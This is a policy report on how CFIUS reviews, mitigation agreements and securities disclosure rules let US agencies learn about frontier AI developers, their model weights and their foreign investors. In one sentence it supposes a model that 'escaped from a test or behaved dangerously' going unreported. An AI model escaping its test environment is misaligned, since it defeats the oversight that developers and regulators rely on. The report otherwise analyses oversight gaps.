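The fund could begin by paying $6 billion for 3%, with no board or observer seat, no access to technical information and no say in decisions except through its votes as a shareholder. CFIUS would have no jurisdiction, even though a foreign government is behind the purchase, because the stake is too small to give the fund control and brings none of the privileges that make a minority investment reviewable. The developer could send the fund detailed financial results without changing this. If the developer later gave the fund an observer seat, CFIUS could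 review that change.

Suppose the fund instead pays $20 billion for 10%, an observer seat and regular technical briefings. It would probably still not have control if other shareholders held much larger stakes and it couldn't veto important decisions. But the observer seat makes the deal a covered investment, so CFIUS can review it.

If the developer withheld the observer seat but still gave the fund briefings, CFIUS would probably lose its jurisdiction. The models in this example aren't a critical technology, so what the fund learns about them isn't "technical information" as the statute defines it. Yet a foreign government might learn far more from the briefings than from board meetings. Commerce could largely close this serious gap by controlling the weights of advanced models in a way that made them a critical technology.

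The parties would not have to file for the 10% purchase because the fund is buying less than 25% of the developer, even though the state owns all of the fund, above the 49% threshold. The fund would have to spend $50 billion to reach 25%. If the models were under export controls like those of June 2026, and those controls made them a critical technology, the same purchase would require a filing and the briefings would count.

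The fund might still file voluntarily to protect its $20 billion. If CFIUS accepted a notice on March 1, the intelligence analysis would be due at the end of the month and the review would finish in mid-April. An investigation could last until the end of May. With an extension and a presidential decision, the case might not end until late June. The developer might have released a new model by then.

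### The unreleased model, with no foreign investor

If Americans own all of the hypothetical developer whose internal model is very good at finding software flaws, CFIUS has nothing to review. It can't send the company a general questionnaire, as the FTC can under section 6(b). Neither the model's danger nor the sale of 3% to the state fund would change this.

The 10% deal would give CFIUS a chance to find out about the developer's unreleased models. If the parties filed a notice, the section on products might mention only what the company sells, but a Treasury engineer could ask which unreleased models the briefings would cover. The developer would have a few days to answer. A full answer could give the government months of notice before a model's release, and CFIUS's chair could share the answer with another agency if national security required it.

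Whether CFIUS learns about a model this way depends on the timing of a foreign investment that the developer may never need. If the company finished training the model a month after CFIUS cleared the investment, it would not have to tell the committee unless a mitigation agreement required it to.

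## What CFIUS has learned from AI transactions

CFIUS must normally keep secret what companies tell it, including the fact that they have filed, so outsiders hear about its AI cases only when a company announces one or someone leaks it. The best-known cases involve two chip companies, neither of them a frontier developer, and the stakes that MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, holds in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

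| Investor and company | Did CFIUS review the deal? | Known outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Prosperity7 in Rain AI | Reported, from unnamed sources | Prosperity7 sold its shares |
| G42 in Cerebras | Confirmed by Cerebras | Clearance in March 2025 |
| MGX in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | Only presumed | MGX has kept investing |

### Two chip companies

Rain AI is a start-up that designs AI chips inspired by the brain, and OpenAI's Sam Altman was an early investor. In 2022 Prosperity7, a $1 billion venture fund that the Saudi oil company Aramco controls, was a lead investor in Rain's $25 million funding round. Bloomberg News' *US Compels Saudi Fund to Exit AI Chip Startup Backed by Altman* (2023) reports that CFIUS later told the fund to unwind the deal. Prosperity7 sold its shares to Grep VC, a Silicon Valley firm.

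The data firm PitchBook recorded the sale, but the claim that an instruction from CFIUS prompted the sale came from anonymous sources. CFIUS said it couldn't comment, and neither Altman nor the companies replied to Bloomberg News. If the account is right, CFIUS was willing to undo a small investment in a company with early-stage technology. Its officials may have learned a good deal about Rain's chip designs, but Rain's files would not show how OpenAI trains its models or protects their weights.

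Cerebras makes AI chips that compete with Nvidia's. It announced on March 31, 2025 that CFIUS had cleared an investment by G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. Reuters had reported in October 2024 that the delayed review would probably force Cerebras to postpone its IPO. The clearance came almost six months after that report. A single filing can take at most 120 days, so the parties probably filed more than once or waited a long time for CFIUS to accept their notice.

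G42 was a difficult investor to clear because of its links to China. According to the Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale*, it had close business ties to companies associated with the Chinese military, including Huawei. US intelligence officials had also reportedly caught it providing American technology that China used to improve its missiles. G42 promised to give up its Chinese holdings, but press reports suggested it had tried to hide them in a new investment firm. CFIUS may therefore have spent more of its time on G42 than on Cerebras's technology. CFIUS does not publish its conditions, so the clearance alone does not show whether G42 had to accept limits on what it could learn about the chips.

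### MGX's stakes in three rival developers

G42 and Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, launched MGX in 2024. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), chairs both G42 and MGX. In February 2026 MGX was approaching a target of more than $100 billion in assets under management, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi's $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). Varghese (2026), in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*, lists its investments in frontier developers:

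- **Anthropic:** MGX already held a stake when it co-led a $30 billion round. It then joined a $65 billion round and bought more shares in the IPO in November 2026.
- **OpenAI:** MGX co-led a $122 billion round, its fifth follow-on investment in the company.
- **xAI:** MGX joined a $20 billion round. It has also invested in SpaceX, which now owns xAI.

These totals include other investors' money, so they don't show how much of each company MGX owns. MGX said its Anthropic stake had an unrealized gain of about $20 billion at the closing price on November 19, so the stake must be worth more than that. Twenty billion dollars is about 2% of Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in the $65 billion round, and it would be a smaller percentage if the stock market valued the company more highly. MGX could own a few percent of Anthropic, but its stake is probably far below the 25% at which a state-backed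 investor must file with CFIUS.

MGX's rights in Anthropic matter more than the size of its stake. *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (Varghese and Semafor, 2026) covers the investment but not whether MGX received an observer seat or technical briefings. In an opinion piece for CEPA, a think tank, Elly Rostoum distinguishes a foreign investor's financial stake in a company from its access to the company's technology. She notes that a company may be legally barred from sharing controlled technology even with an approved investor. That protection is weak for AI models, because few are under export controls.

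We can only infer whether CFIUS has reviewed any of these stakes. MGX has good reason to seek clearance because it has put billions of dollars into several rounds, and investors from the UAE file often. But if its stakes are small and bring no privileges, CFIUS has no jurisdiction over them. Officials may also have asked about the stakes without requesting a filing. Covington, a law firm that advises companies on CFIUS cases, has found that the agencies are often willing to settle their questions this way.

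The government could learn things from a review of MGX that it could not learn from a review of one developer. In its annual report for 2025, CFIUS lists investors who make multiple investments in a single sector among its national security considerations. MGX has invested in three rival developers. If all three briefed MGX, its staff could compare their methods and plans, which no single developer could do. CFIUS could ask what MGX's staff had learned from each company and who else in Abu Dhabi had seen it.

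Qatar's sovereign wealth fund also has stakes in Anthropic and xAI, and HUMAIN, a company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, has invested in xAI. Semafor reports that Anthropic at first ruled out money from the region on national security and moral grounds, then changed its mind. Biddle (2026), in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, called this a double standard, because Anthropic had argued in a May 2026 policy paper that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments in AI. He did not show that Abu Dhabi had obtained any of Anthropic's technology.

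### The Senate Democrats' allegations

The Senate Banking Democrats connect CFIUS's recent decisions to the Trump family's business. Four days before President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, a company associated with Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, the family's cryptocurrency company. The Democrats list ten government actions that benefited the UAE. Two involved CFIUS: the Cerebras clearance and the fast-track program for frequent investors. The Treasury announced that program on May 8, 2025, after the UAE had reportedly lobbied for it. The Democrats say this record raises the possibility of an unprecedented "pay to play" scheme.

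The Democrats' evidence on CFIUS is mostly about timing. It shows that the Sheikh's interests gained from the decisions, but not that anyone at the committee acted because of the investment. The Cerebras review had begun under President Biden and was unfinished when he left office. The Democrats do not discuss MGX's stakes in the frontier developers, which matter more for the security of advanced AI than G42's investment in a chip company.

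CFIUS generally maintains that it does not clear a deal while any national security concern remains unresolved. The Treasury attributes the fast-track program to the President's America First Investment Policy of February 2025, in which he called for more investment from allies and partners. UAE officials welcomed the program. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, responded to a 2023 New York Times investigation of the company's links to China by saying that he had not finished reading it, according to a Fortune headline that the Democrats cite. None of this answers the specific allegation about Cerebras. The best evidence would be CFIUS's own risk analysis, which is confidential.

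### The figures for 2025

CFIUS published its annual report for 2025 on August 7, 2026. The table compares its main figures with those for 2024. The figures come from Kirkland & Ellis and from A&O Shearman's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report*.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Transactions reviewed or assessed | 325 | 347 |
| Full notices | 209 | 207 |
| Short declarations | 116 | 140 |
| Notices that went to an investigation | 116 | 114 |
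| Notices with mitigation measures or conditions | 25 | 25 |
| Mitigation agreements and conditions under monitoring | 242 | 234 |
| Site visits to check compliance | 79 | 40 |
| Official inquiries into unfiled deals | 76 | 62 |
| Filings requested for unfiled deals | 12 | 9 |

Of the 25 notices with mitigation measures or conditions in 2025, only 15 led to a deal that CFIUS cleared under a mitigation agreement. Most of the rest involved deals the parties abandoned or temporary protections during a review. This probably explains why Covington puts the share of notices with mitigation at 8%, while the official figure is 12%. Either way, the great majority of companies leave a review with no continuing duty to report to the government.

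The annual report contains no figures on AI. Its examples of advanced technologies in CFIUS cases include semiconductors, biotechnology and cybersecurity, but not AI. CFIUS sorts US companies by standard industry codes, which have no category for AI developers. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists the SEC's code for prepackaged software on its cover. The closest category in the CFIUS figures is software publishers, which accounted for 20 notices and four declarations in 2025. A filing about a frontier developer could be counted there, or under research services or computer systems design.

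CFIUS also counted 166 transactions involving critical technology companies, a figure that would include an AI developer only if its models or something else it made were under export controls. UAE investors took part in eight of the 166, and filed 18 notices and six declarations across all industries. If refiled cases count only once, Japan, the UAE and Canada were the leading sources of notices, so CFIUS knows some Emirati investors well. But the public can't tell whether CFIUS asked any of them about a frontier developer in 2025.

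### How a mitigation agreement works over time

A mitigation agreement is the only part of the CFIUS process that lets officials keep monitoring a company after a deal closes, and it can last for years. CFIUS may use one to reduce a national security risk that "arises as a result of the covered transaction", so an agreement with an AI company is tied to the foreign investment and not to the dangers of the company's technology in general.

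CFIUS can propose terms once it identifies a risk. The parties then negotiate, often over more than one filing. Since December 2024, the committee has been able to set deadlines for their responses. It can also impose temporary protections during a review, for instance to keep an investor away from sensitive technology. The agencies most concerned sign the final agreement. Seven agencies signed at least one of the agreements CFIUS used to clear deals in 2025.

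Monitoring then passes to the Treasury and at least one other agency. They begin with a meeting to introduce the monitoring team and settle questions about what the terms mean. The company writes detailed compliance policies and trains the employees whose work the agreement affects. After that, officials can learn about the company through several people and procedures:

- **Security officer:** The company appoints someone the government has approved to run compliance from the inside. CFIUS can also require an approved director or board observer.
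- **Third-party monitor:** An outside firm follows the company's compliance and communicates regularly with the agencies.
- **Auditor:** An independent firm examines whether the company has kept to the terms.
- **Reports:** The company reports periodically, discloses actual or suspected violations and answers the agencies' questions.
- **Site visits:** Officials interview executives and ordinary employees, inspect records and computer systems, and check who can enter a building or log in to a system.

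Interviews with ordinary employees are especially useful because the people who manage access to a system often know about shortcuts that aren't in any written policy. Monitors and auditors may be less reliable if they depend on the company for future work. CFIUS has required some companies to prevent or disclose such conflicts of interest.

If a company breaks a mitigation agreement, the agencies usually try to fix the problem first, and many violations never lead to a penalty. In 2024, however, CFIUS imposed penalties of $60 million, $18 million and $8.5 million for such breaches. It can also reopen a deal after a material breach, require the company to file its future deals for up to five years, or ask a court for an injunction. Even the $60 million penalty would be small for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but reopening a deal could force the company's investor to sell.

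### What an agreement could show about model weights

Suppose the state fund from the earlier example buys 10% of a frontier developer and gets an observer seat and technical briefings. CFIUS decides that the fund might pass what it learns to its government, and clears the deal on condition that the developer denies the fund access to its model weights. In 2025 the committee used every type of condition in the table below, though its annual report does not show whether any applied to a frontier developer.

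| Type of term | Possible use at a frontier developer | What officials could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Only authorized people may use certain technology or systems | A short list of employees who may copy weights | Who has access to the weights |
| Separate computer networks | No connection between the fund's systems and the training cluster | How the developer isolates its most valuable systems |
| Government approval before data moves to a new location | Notice before the weights go to another data center | Where the developer keeps its copies |
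| Approval of visits by foreign nationals | Approval before the fund's engineers come to the office | Who visited and which teams they met |
| Review of contracts before outsiders get access to systems | Checks on cloud providers and contractors | Which other companies can reach the weights |

Such an agreement would cover most of the second heading of the 2023 reporting duty, on the ownership, possession and protection of weights. It would be better in one respect, because officials could inspect the developer's access controls themselves instead of relying on its description of them. Officials would also receive some incident reports. For example, if an engineer from the fund copied a file without permission, the developer would have to report it as a violation.

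Other serious incidents might go unreported. If a criminal group stole the weights through a cloud provider, the theft would count as a violation only if the developer had broken one of its promises in the agreement. The developer also wouldn't have to report that a model had escaped from a test or behaved dangerously, since neither has anything to do with the fund. Officials might ask for red-team results during the review, to judge how much harm the fund could do with the model, but the same limit would make it harder for them to justify demanding new results every six months.

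How officials drafted the agreement would affect whether they learned about the hypothetical model that a developer uses only internally to find software flaws. If the agreement protected "released models", the developer could leave this one out. If it protected the weights of every model above a certain size, the developer would have to include this one in its access lists and storage plans. Officials would then know that the model existed, but would still have to ask what it could do. The Treasury's new technical office could help with the drafting and the follow-up questions. HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026) suggests that the office may influence the scope of CFIUS's information requests and the design of mitigation measures, particularly in fields such as AI.

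An agreement may also end before the security problem does. CFIUS terminated 23 agreements and conditions in 2025. If the fund sold its shares, which is easy once a developer is publicly traded, the reason for the agreement would disappear. The government could then stop receiving information about the weights, even if they had become more dangerous.

### Less monitoring than before

In 2025 CFIUS made about one site visit for every six agreements it was monitoring, down from about one for every three in 2024. Covington attributes the fall to staff losses, new responsibilities and early pauses on spending and travel, while Kirkland & Ellis points to government shutdowns. The causes may be temporary, but a developer that gets few visits has more freedom to describe its security as it likes. CFIUS also reported no penalties for 2025, though it formally found that parties had failed to make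 two mandatory filings.

Current policy also discourages the kind of agreement that would be most useful for monitoring an AI company. In the America First Investment Policy, the President directed officials to stop using complex and open-ended agreements and to prefer "concrete actions that companies can complete within a specific time" (quoted by A&O Shearman). This is sensible for a risk a company can remove once, for instance by selling a factory next to a military base. But model weights need protection for as long as they are valuable, and the developer keeps producing new ones. Kirkland & Ellis describe the ban on open-ended agreements as applying to investments from adversary countries, so it may not reach a Gulf fund, but the preference for terms a company can complete could still influence what CFIUS asks for.

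A change at the Justice Department may matter more for AI, because the department usually leads CFIUS's reviews of companies with a lot of sensitive personal data. Such data is the most likely reason for CFIUS to have jurisdiction over a frontier developer. According to Covington, the department now insists less on mitigation when no party has a close tie to China or another country of concern. It required mitigation in 14% of the cases it led in fiscal year 2025, less than half its average for the previous five years. A Gulf fund that persuaded officials it was independent of China might therefore get its investment in a chatbot developer cleared without a mitigation agreement.

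### The Known Investor Program

In 2025, the Treasury began piloting a fast-track program to speed up investment from allies and partners. Frequent investors answer questions about themselves before they have a deal to file. Under the America First Investment Policy, favorable treatment depends on an investor's "verifiable distance" and independence from foreign adversaries. An Emirati investor with links to G42 would find that distance and independence the hardest part to prove.

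Supporters can argue that CFIUS needs to save time. The lapse in government funding from February to April 2026 created a substantial backlog, and many experienced officials have left. Those who remain also work on other programs, including restrictions on American investment abroad. If they no longer had to ask a Canadian pension fund the same questions about its ownership five times a year, they could spend longer on a deal that gave a foreign state access to a frontier developer, and visit more of the companies that already have agreements.

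The government could also learn more about investors through the program. A fund that wants faster treatment has a reason to explain its owners, partners and links to China in advance, even if its next investment would be too small for CFIUS to review. If MGX took part, officials might learn how it separates its own staff from G42's and who receives its reports on the companies it invests in. That information would be useful even if CFIUS had never reviewed MGX's stake in Anthropic.

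The case against the program is that the investors most likely to benefit include those most active in AI. Gulf funds invest often and in very large amounts, so they would gain more from a fast track than investors that rarely file. An investor's circumstances can also change after CFIUS becomes familiar with it. G42's promise to give up its Chinese holdings shows why officials need to keep checking, since an investor can satisfy a questionnaire by moving an asset to a related firm while remaining connected to it.

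A trustworthy investor can also buy into a badly protected company. If officials asked the developer fewer questions because the buyer was a "known investor", they would shorten the part of the review from which they learn the most about AI.

So far there is little evidence of either the benefit or the harm. In August 2026 Covington called the results mixed. It said that taking part required considerable time and information, and that it had not seen the program make reviews more efficient or predictable, or change how CFIUS handled deals that posed a risk. It expected the committee to keep examining the target company thoroughly, whoever the investor was. The Treasury should make that an explicit rule for frontier developers. Reviews would then settle questions about who the investor is faster, but still include a full set of questions about the models, the weights and what the investor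 will be able to see.

In a science and technology strategy released in August 2026, the administration also said it intends to expand CFIUS's jurisdiction over critical technology. If the expansion covered advanced models, a staff that managed only 40 site visits in a year would have more AI deals to examine and more agreements to monitor.

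## What securities law asks of a private AI company

Securities law applies whenever a company sells shares to anyone, while CFIUS can question a developer only about its foreign investors. Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company must register a sale with the SEC and publish detailed information about itself, unless an exemption applies. Frontier developers have raised large sums under the exemption for sales "not involving any public offering." Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had raised $65 billion from private investors shortly before it started the process of going public.

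### How a developer avoids registration

The 1933 Act doesn't define a public offering, but the Supreme Court supplied a test in *SEC v. Ralston Purina Co.* (1953). Ralston Purina, a food company, had sold shares to hundreds of its employees. The Court asked whether the buyers could "fend for themselves". Many of the employees had no access to the kind of information a registration statement contains, so the company should have registered the sale. A sovereign wealth fund is in a different position, because it can refuse to invest until it has seen the accounts.

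In 1982 the SEC turned this idea into a set of rules called Regulation D. Under Rule 506(b), a company that doesn't advertise the sale to the public can raise an unlimited amount from any number of "accredited investors". Accredited investors include most large institutions and people who earn more than $200,000 a year or have more than $1 million, not counting their home. The company may also sell to up to 35 other people, but it must give them specified information. If it sells only to accredited investors, the rule doesn't require it to give them any particular information.

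Large investors still demand a lot of information before a funding round. They may see a developer's accounts, customer contracts and product plans, usually after signing a confidentiality agreement. The company doesn't have to send copies of these documents to the SEC.

Developers can also borrow privately. The law firm Davis Polk describes a private placement of xAI debt that pays 12.5% interest and is due in 2030 (*xAI $3 billion senior secured notes offering*).

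### What xAI put on its Form D

A company that relies on Regulation D must send the SEC a short public notice, Form D, within 15 days of the first sale. The SEC doesn't approve the sale or check the company's technology.

xAI's early filings show how little the public gets. In December 2023, as Wagner (2023) reported in *Elon Musk seeks to raise $1 billion for xAI*, the company disclosed that it was seeking $1 billion and had already raised nearly $135 million. The money came from four investors, and xAI had a binding agreement for the rest, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk-backed AI startup X.AI files for $1 billion equity offering*.

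A year later, X.AI Corp. reported a much larger round in its *Form D* (2024). The whole electronic submission is less than 8 kilobytes, about three pages of text. The table shows the main figures from Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Wraps Up $6 Billion in Funding in Latest Round* (2024) alongside what the form requires.

| Subject | What xAI disclosed in December 2024 |
|---|---|
| Amount raised | $6 billion |
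| Exemption | Rule 506(b) |
| Number of investors | 97 |
| Smallest investment | $77,593 |
| Revenue | Nothing; a company may decline to answer |
| Names of investors | Nothing; the form has no such question |
| Valuation | Nothing; the form has no such question |
| Models, security and test results | Nothing; the form has no such questions |

A company must also name its directors and executive officers on Form D. If a foreign fund put its own employee on the board, the employee would be listed, but a fund with only an observer seat could go unnamed. CFIUS staff looking for unfiled deals therefore can't rely on Form D to find out who has invested.

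They could learn more from a press release. xAI's January 2026 announcement of its $20 billion round named MGX and the Qatar Investment Authority as investors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Closed $20 Billion Funding With Nvidia Backing* (2026), but xAI did not say how much each had invested, or how much of the total was debt and how much was equity.

Some funding rounds may not produce a Form D, because a company can rely directly on the exemption in the 1933 Act instead of Regulation D, and a company that uses Regulation D doesn't automatically lose its exemption if it fails to file. A form with a familiar name on it may also be for a different entity. OpenAI Startup Fund's *Form D* (2024) is for a fund vehicle called OpenAI Startup Fund SPV II, not the company that trains the models.

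### Why thousands of shareholders may not count

A private company with enough shareholders must report like a listed one. Section 12(g) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 applies this rule to a company that has more than $10 million in assets and a class of shares "held of record" by at least 2,000 people, or by at least 500 who aren't accredited investors. The company must register the shares within 120 days after the end of its financial year and then publish annual and quarterly reports, even if it never sells a share to the public.

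This rule once made companies report publicly sooner, because until 2012 the limit was 500 holders of any kind. Google had passed that limit by the end of 2003, and its founders wrote that the resulting deadline had accelerated their decision to go public. In 2012 Congress raised the limit and stopped counting people who received their shares as pay in exempt transactions.

Suppose a developer has 4,000 current and former employees who received shares as pay, and 700 outside investors, all of them accredited. Another 1,500 people have invested through a single fund. More than 6,000 people have a financial interest in the company, but it has only 701 holders under section 12(g), because the employees don't count and the fund normally counts as one holder. The fund would not be treated this way if the company used it mainly to avoid the limit.

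If the employees sold their shares to 1,400 different outsiders, those buyers would count and the company would pass 2,000 holders. A developer therefore has a reason to restrict resales and arrange for a few large investors to buy the shares. Mascarenhas reported in *OpenAI Employees Have Cashed Out $3 Billion in Shares* that OpenAI's current and former employees had sold nearly $3 billion of shares since 2021. In one deal, SoftBank bought about $240 million of shares from a small group of them. Such a purchase gives employees cash but adds at most one holder.

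If a private company gives staff more than $10 million in shares within 12 months under Rule 701, the usual exemption for paying employees in shares, it must also give them financial statements and a description of the risks. But the rule doesn't require the company to publish these documents or send them to the SEC.

### The ban on fraud

A company that is exempt from registration is still subject to the ban on fraud. Rule 10b-5 prohibits false or misleading statements about facts that are material to investors in connection with the purchase or sale of any security, so it applies to private funding rounds as well as to trading on a stock exchange.

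The SEC has used securities fraud law against private technology companies. In 2018 it accused the blood-testing company Theranos of raising more than $700 million by exaggerating what its machines could do. In 2025 it accused the founder of Nate, a shopping app, of claiming that AI completed purchases when human contractors did most of the work. To prove such cases, the SEC has to find out how well a product works, so its investigators may see technical records that the public never would.

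If a developer told investors that only 20 employees could copy its model weights but knew that 300 could, the SEC could demand the access records. It wouldn't need to find an injured consumer, as the FTC would in an unfairness case, but it would need to start from something the company had told investors. In 2024 the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* that silence alone doesn't violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements. A developer that makes no claims about its security is therefore harder to investigate, as it would be in an FTC deception case.

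### The inquiry into OpenAI

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive because he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned within days. The SEC then began to investigate whether OpenAI had misled its investors. In December it sent the company a subpoena and asked senior officials to preserve internal documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *US SEC Probes Whether OpenAI Investors Were Misled, WSJ Says* (2024). The Wall Street Journal, as carried by the news site OODA Loop, reported that the agency also sought records from current and former officials and directors and was examining Altman's internal communications.

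Although OpenAI had no listed shares, the SEC could act because the company had raised money from outside investors, according to TheWrap's *Regulators Probe Whether OpenAI CEO Shuffle Misled Investors*. Once the SEC issues a formal order of investigation, its staff can compel witnesses to testify and companies to produce records, as PYMNTS notes in *SEC Investigates Whether Sam Altman’s Politicking Misled OpenAI Investors*.

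The SEC's inquiry might have revealed something about safety if the agency obtained the board's messages. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove Altman, said in May 2024 that he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. However, OpenAI said in March 2024 that WilmerHale, the law firm it hired to review the dismissal, had found a breakdown in trust. According to OpenAI, the board had not acted out of concern about product safety, security or statements to investors.

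Quartz reported that the SEC had not identified any particular statement by Altman as misleading. By early December 2026 the SEC had announced no charges, and there was no public report that it had closed the inquiry. The inquiry may have ended anyway, because the SEC often closes investigations without accusing anyone and seldom announces that it has done so. The public has learned nothing about OpenAI's models from this inquiry.

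### The complaint about employee agreements

Employees can alert the SEC to misleading claims it would otherwise miss. Under its whistleblower program, people whose information leads to penalties of more than $1 million may receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. Rule 21F-17 prohibits anyone from impeding such reports, for instance by enforcing a confidentiality agreement.

In 2024 one or more anonymous whistleblowers filed a complaint accusing OpenAI of breaking this rule. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* covers their follow-up letter to the SEC's chairman, dated July 1. They alleged that OpenAI required employees to give up whistleblower awards and to get its consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make such disclosures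 and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit paperwork.

A company that agrees to change its wording can still be fined, as KBR, an engineering company, was in 2015 in the SEC's first case under the rule. The rule also covers private companies. The SEC (2023) fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing employees waive whistleblower awards. A similar fine would be trivial for OpenAI, but an SEC order could require it to tell former staff that they were free to speak.

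On August 1, 2024, Senator Charles Grassley (2024) asked OpenAI whether it had changed its agreements and how many times employees had requested permission to go to federal authorities. He also asked how many SEC investigations the company had faced since 2023 and how each had ended. A full answer would have shown how the earlier inquiry ended, if it was over by then.

The SEC has taken no publicly known action against OpenAI over the complaint. The political climate makes action less likely. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) reports that the agency has de-emphasized cases under Rule 21F-17 and had brought only one AI-related fraud case under its current chairman by the end of March 2026. But the time limit for fraud cases will outlast this administration, so a later administration could still act on some of what employees report now.

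The rule's more basic weakness as a source of security information is that it protects only reports about possible violations of securities law. A company can have a dangerous model or badly protected weights without misleading an investor. In a 2024 open letter quoted by the Institute for Law & AI, staff at several AI companies said whistleblower protections in general were insufficient because many of the risks they worried about were "not yet regulated".

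Senator Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. According to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, it would protect employees and contractors who report a serious danger to public safety or national security, or security failures that could let someone acquire emerging AI technology.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lets staff report unsafe model behavior and inadequate safeguards, and defines retaliation to include isolating someone for speaking up. But the company can rewrite the policy, and a report to a manager doesn't reach the government.

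### What Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet have reported

The three cloud companies that invested in OpenAI and Anthropic are publicly traded, so they must publish accounts, and a large stake in a private developer affects their profits. After OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of the company, worth about $135 billion, according to the financial news site Caproasia.

Microsoft includes a share of OpenAI's losses in its own results. These losses reduced Microsoft's net income by $3.1 billion in the quarter that ended in September 2025. Analysts used that figure to estimate that OpenAI had lost around $12 billion that quarter, a loss OpenAI had not published. In the following quarter, Microsoft reported a $7.6 billion gain from the investment, mainly because of OpenAI's reorganization.

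Amazon reported a pre-tax gain of $9.5 billion on Anthropic for the third quarter of 2025. Alphabet gave less detail, reporting an $8 billion gain in early 2025 on "a private company", which the press took to be Anthropic. The public learned from court documents that Alphabet owned 14% of Anthropic. These figures all predate Anthropic's listing, which gave its shares a market price.

Accounting rules require a listed investor to record what a stake is worth and how it affects profits, so the information it discloses about a private AI company is financial. If Anthropic trained a much better model, Amazon's stake might become more valuable, but Amazon could report the gain without mentioning the model. The theft of a developer's weights might likewise appear only as a lower valuation, or not at all if nobody had heard about it.

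The most useful figure for a security agency may be how much computing a company plans to buy. In January 2026 Microsoft reported $625 billion in contracted future revenue from commercial customers, about 45% of it from OpenAI. OpenAI's share, about $280 billion, gives a rough idea of how much computing it planned to buy, but not of how much of that computing will go to training or what the resulting models will be able to do.

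### OpenAI is the last large private developer

Much of this changed in 2026. SpaceX, which had taken over xAI in February, listed its shares on June 12 (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*). Its filing made xAI's accounts public for the first time, according to AI Productivity's *xAI Becomes First Major AI Lab to Open Its Books*. Anthropic followed in November.

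| Developer | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Private, with a listing expected in the first half of 2027 |
| Anthropic | Listed in November 2026 |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, which listed in June 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, a listed company |
| Meta | Listed since 2012 |

OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the SEC. Fortune (2026) quoted one of its executives as saying that once a company is public, "the SEC is governing you". But in September, Sam Altman ruled out a 2026 listing (The National, *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks*, 2026). He said the company would not rush (Estrada, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, 2026).

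Weak investor demand may also have contributed to the delay. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that OpenAI is now seeking up to $20 billion from private investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it sought $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but investors showed less interest than it expected. It had raised about $11 billion by December 2, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026).

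Because OpenAI submitted its draft confidentially, the SEC already has more information about the company than the public does. SEC staff can comment on a draft and ask for changes before the public sees it. Anthropic (2026) announced its draft on June 1, and its public filing followed almost five months after the draft. If OpenAI abandoned its listing without filing publicly, its draft could stay confidential.

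The SEC reviews draft filings to protect investors. A group of state attorneys general sent it a letter urging it to examine OpenAI's filings closely. According to Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI's Public Offering*, they called for disclosure of conflicts of interest, material relationships and executives' transactions. Those subjects matter to shareholders but have little to do with how well OpenAI protects its model weights.

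### When only investors know about the model

Suppose the hypothetical developer is private and still uses its model only internally, to find software flaws. It raises $30 billion from accredited investors to train a successor. It reports the amount and the number of investors on Form D. It has fewer than 2,000 holders of record, so it publishes no accounts. A listed partner reports a gain on its stake but doesn't explain it. The developer has complied with securities law, but neither the government nor the makers of the flawed software know about the model.

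The company could break the law if it lied to its investors, for instance by saying that none of its models could find serious flaws. Saying nothing would be safer, but the company would have to be more careful if it bought shares back from employees who didn't know about the model. A company that trades in its own shares while hiding important good news may be committing fraud. The company could avoid this by telling those employees in confidence or letting an outside investor buy the shares.

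The developer might choose to tell large investors about its secret model, because an impressive model could raise the company's valuation. A foreign sovereign wealth fund might then hear about the model in a sales presentation before any US agency did.

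## What a listed AI company must disclose

A company that wants to sell shares to the general public must first publish a long account of its business, finances and risks, and must keep publishing reports for as long as it stays listed. In 2026 Anthropic became the first listed US company whose main business is training frontier models. On June 1, it announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the SEC, without a price or number of shares. It published the filing, its Form S-1, on October 26. The SEC declared it effective on November 18, and trading began the next day.

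SEC staff received the draft in June, but the public had only 23 days to read the filing before it took effect. The staff check whether a company has answered the required questions clearly and completely, but they don't test its technology. Anthropic had to state on the cover of its filing that the SEC had not judged whether the prospectus was accurate, and that claiming otherwise was a crime.

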